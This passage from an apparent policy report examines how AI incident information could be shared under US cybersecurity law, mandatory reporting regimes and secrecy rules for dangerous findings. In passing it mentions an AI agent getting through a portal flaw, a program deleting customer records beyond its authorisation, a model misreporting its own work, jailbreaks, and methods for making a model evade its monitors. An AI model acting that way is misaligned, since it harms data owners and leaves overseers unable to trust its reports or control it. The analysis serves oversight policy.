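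The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or its data. The definition does not mention a human attacker, and an AI agent can take such an action without anybody intending it. It therefore seems to cover the technical part of the Medicare case, since OpenAI could describe the portal's flaw and how the agent got through it.

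Other failures fit less well:

- If a company gives an AI program permission to tidy a database and it deletes customer records, the data has been harmed but no security control has failed. The Act also covers harm caused by an "incident", but federal law defines that as something that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority". The company could argue that it authorised the program to tidy the records, not to delete them. A court might or might not agree.
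- If a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the prompt that defeated its safeguards is probably not an indicator. The Act defines security controls as protecting information systems, and a chatbot's refusal to help with a weapon protects people.
- If a model misreports the results of its own work, there may be no vulnerability and no unauthorised effort at all.

The second case matters most for existing exchanges, because the Frontier Model Forum's members share jailbreaks. A jailbreak that makes an AI assistant leak private files would be much more likely to qualify for protection than one that extracts dangerous biological knowledge.

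These are readings of the text, and companies' lawyers may be more cautious. The Wiley alert advises companies to check whether the Act fully covers even Gold Eagle, which deals with ordinary software flaws, and suggests contracts as an alternative. GAO, the congressional auditor, reported on 20 November 2026 that experts see uncertainty over liability as a main reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO added that AI-specific threats are difficult to report because the law predates generative AI.

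The Internet Governance Project calls the legal obstacles to sharing "a myth", because competition authorities have long accepted that exchanging technical data about cyber threats is different from exchanging prices. This answers fears about antitrust law well, but it does not help a developer whose report describes its own mistake. That developer mainly fears a lawsuit from the victim or a penalty from a regulator.

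### What compulsion did to cyber incident reporting

A government can make voluntary reporting safer for developers by giving them legal protection, or it can require them to report. Experience with cyberattacks suggests that mandatory reporting produces more reports only if the threshold for reporting is low enough, and that many of those reports will contain little information.

American power companies had to report a cyberattack only if it had compromised or disrupted a task that kept the grid reliable. Under this high threshold, the industry's reliability organisation recorded no reportable incidents in 2016. The same year, the government's response team for industrial control systems dealt with 59 incidents in the energy sector. Not all of these were missing reports, because most may have been minor and some concerned oil and gas companies. But the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission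 concluded that the rule could understate the threat, and in 2018 it ordered a broader one that included attempted attacks.

SB 53's threshold could have the same effect. If California's first summary lists no incidents, that would not be evidence that the models behaved well.

Since December 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The law firm Paul Hastings found that disclosed incidents rose by about 60 per cent after the rule, but that fewer than a tenth of the disclosures described the material impact. The rule exists to inform investors, and the regulator did not want companies to publish details that would help attackers, so a confidential report could contain more. But a company under a deadline has reason to write the least that satisfies the rule, especially when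 its lawyers expect others to use the text against it.

Even brief compulsory notices can help if they reach people who can act on them. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) that state laws requiring companies to notify people whose data had been stolen reduced identity theft from such breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. A person who receives a notice can close an account without knowing how the thieves got in, but a developer can't fix a model with so little information.

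The largest American test of mandatory incident reporting has not begun. The 2022 law on cyber incidents will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks to CISA within 72 hours, but the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. The White House has been reviewing the rule since 1 October 2026.

Mandatory reporting therefore addresses one cause of the decline of AIS, which is that participants could choose to contribute nothing. The developer still has to do the work of writing a useful report, just as the work of filling in STIX's optional fields fell to those who produced the data. Legislators could require more useful reports rather than faster ones, for example by giving developers 60 days to supply a test that others can run. A small company might find this expensive, and the authority would have to judge whether the test was any good.

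### Findings too dangerous to circulate

Some findings would be dangerous in the wrong hands even if a company documented them well. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026 addressed weaknesses that the companies' models had found and the companies had reported to the US government. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

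An ordinary indicator loses its value if attackers see it, but a weakness in widely used cryptography becomes more harmful, because attackers then know what to attack and replacing the cryptography in millions of devices can take years. Each new recipient increases the risk. If every recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a finding, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n recipients, which is about 10 per cent for ten recipients and 63 per cent for a hundred, close to the 105 members AIS had in 2024.

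Secrecy is also risky, because if a hostile state has already found a weakness, keeping it from defenders protects only the attacker. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), argued for careful disclosure but warned that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs.

One compromise is to circulate the remedy before the finding. A government can tell banks to replace an algorithm by a certain date without explaining exactly what is wrong with it. The banks can't check the warning, so they have to trust it. This works when the agency is trusted and the finding is rare and serious. It would not work for hundreds of unexplained warnings, which customers of threat feeds learned to ignore.

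Few AI failures are this sensitive. Nobody learned how to do anything harmful from the false police tip. A reliable way to make a model evade its monitors is closer to the cryptographic case, because people could use it to remove safeguards. An exchange therefore needs at least two levels of access, and someone has to decide quickly which level each report gets. If developers made that decision alone, they could classify an embarrassing failure as a dangerous one.

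### Old causes in the new schemes

Every federal scheme described here is voluntary, so each has the weakness that left AIS dependent on a few contributors. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and if one stopped contributing, Gold Eagle could lose much of what it receives. But a company may have a stronger reason to contribute to Gold Eagle than it had to contribute to AIS, because the clearinghouse helps fix software the company uses.

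Legal protection for voluntary sharing is no more stable than before. State and European reporting duties do not depend on the 2015 Act, so they would continue if it lapsed again.

Mandatory reporting may also recreate the problem of matching records. After 1 January 2027, a developer could have to report the same event to three authorities, under different definitions and deadlines. Regulators in Brussels might record a cybersecurity breach while those in California record nothing, or all three authorities might describe the event differently. Unless they agree on a common identifier for each incident, nobody will be able to add up their figures or tell whether differences between them come from the models or from the reporting rules.
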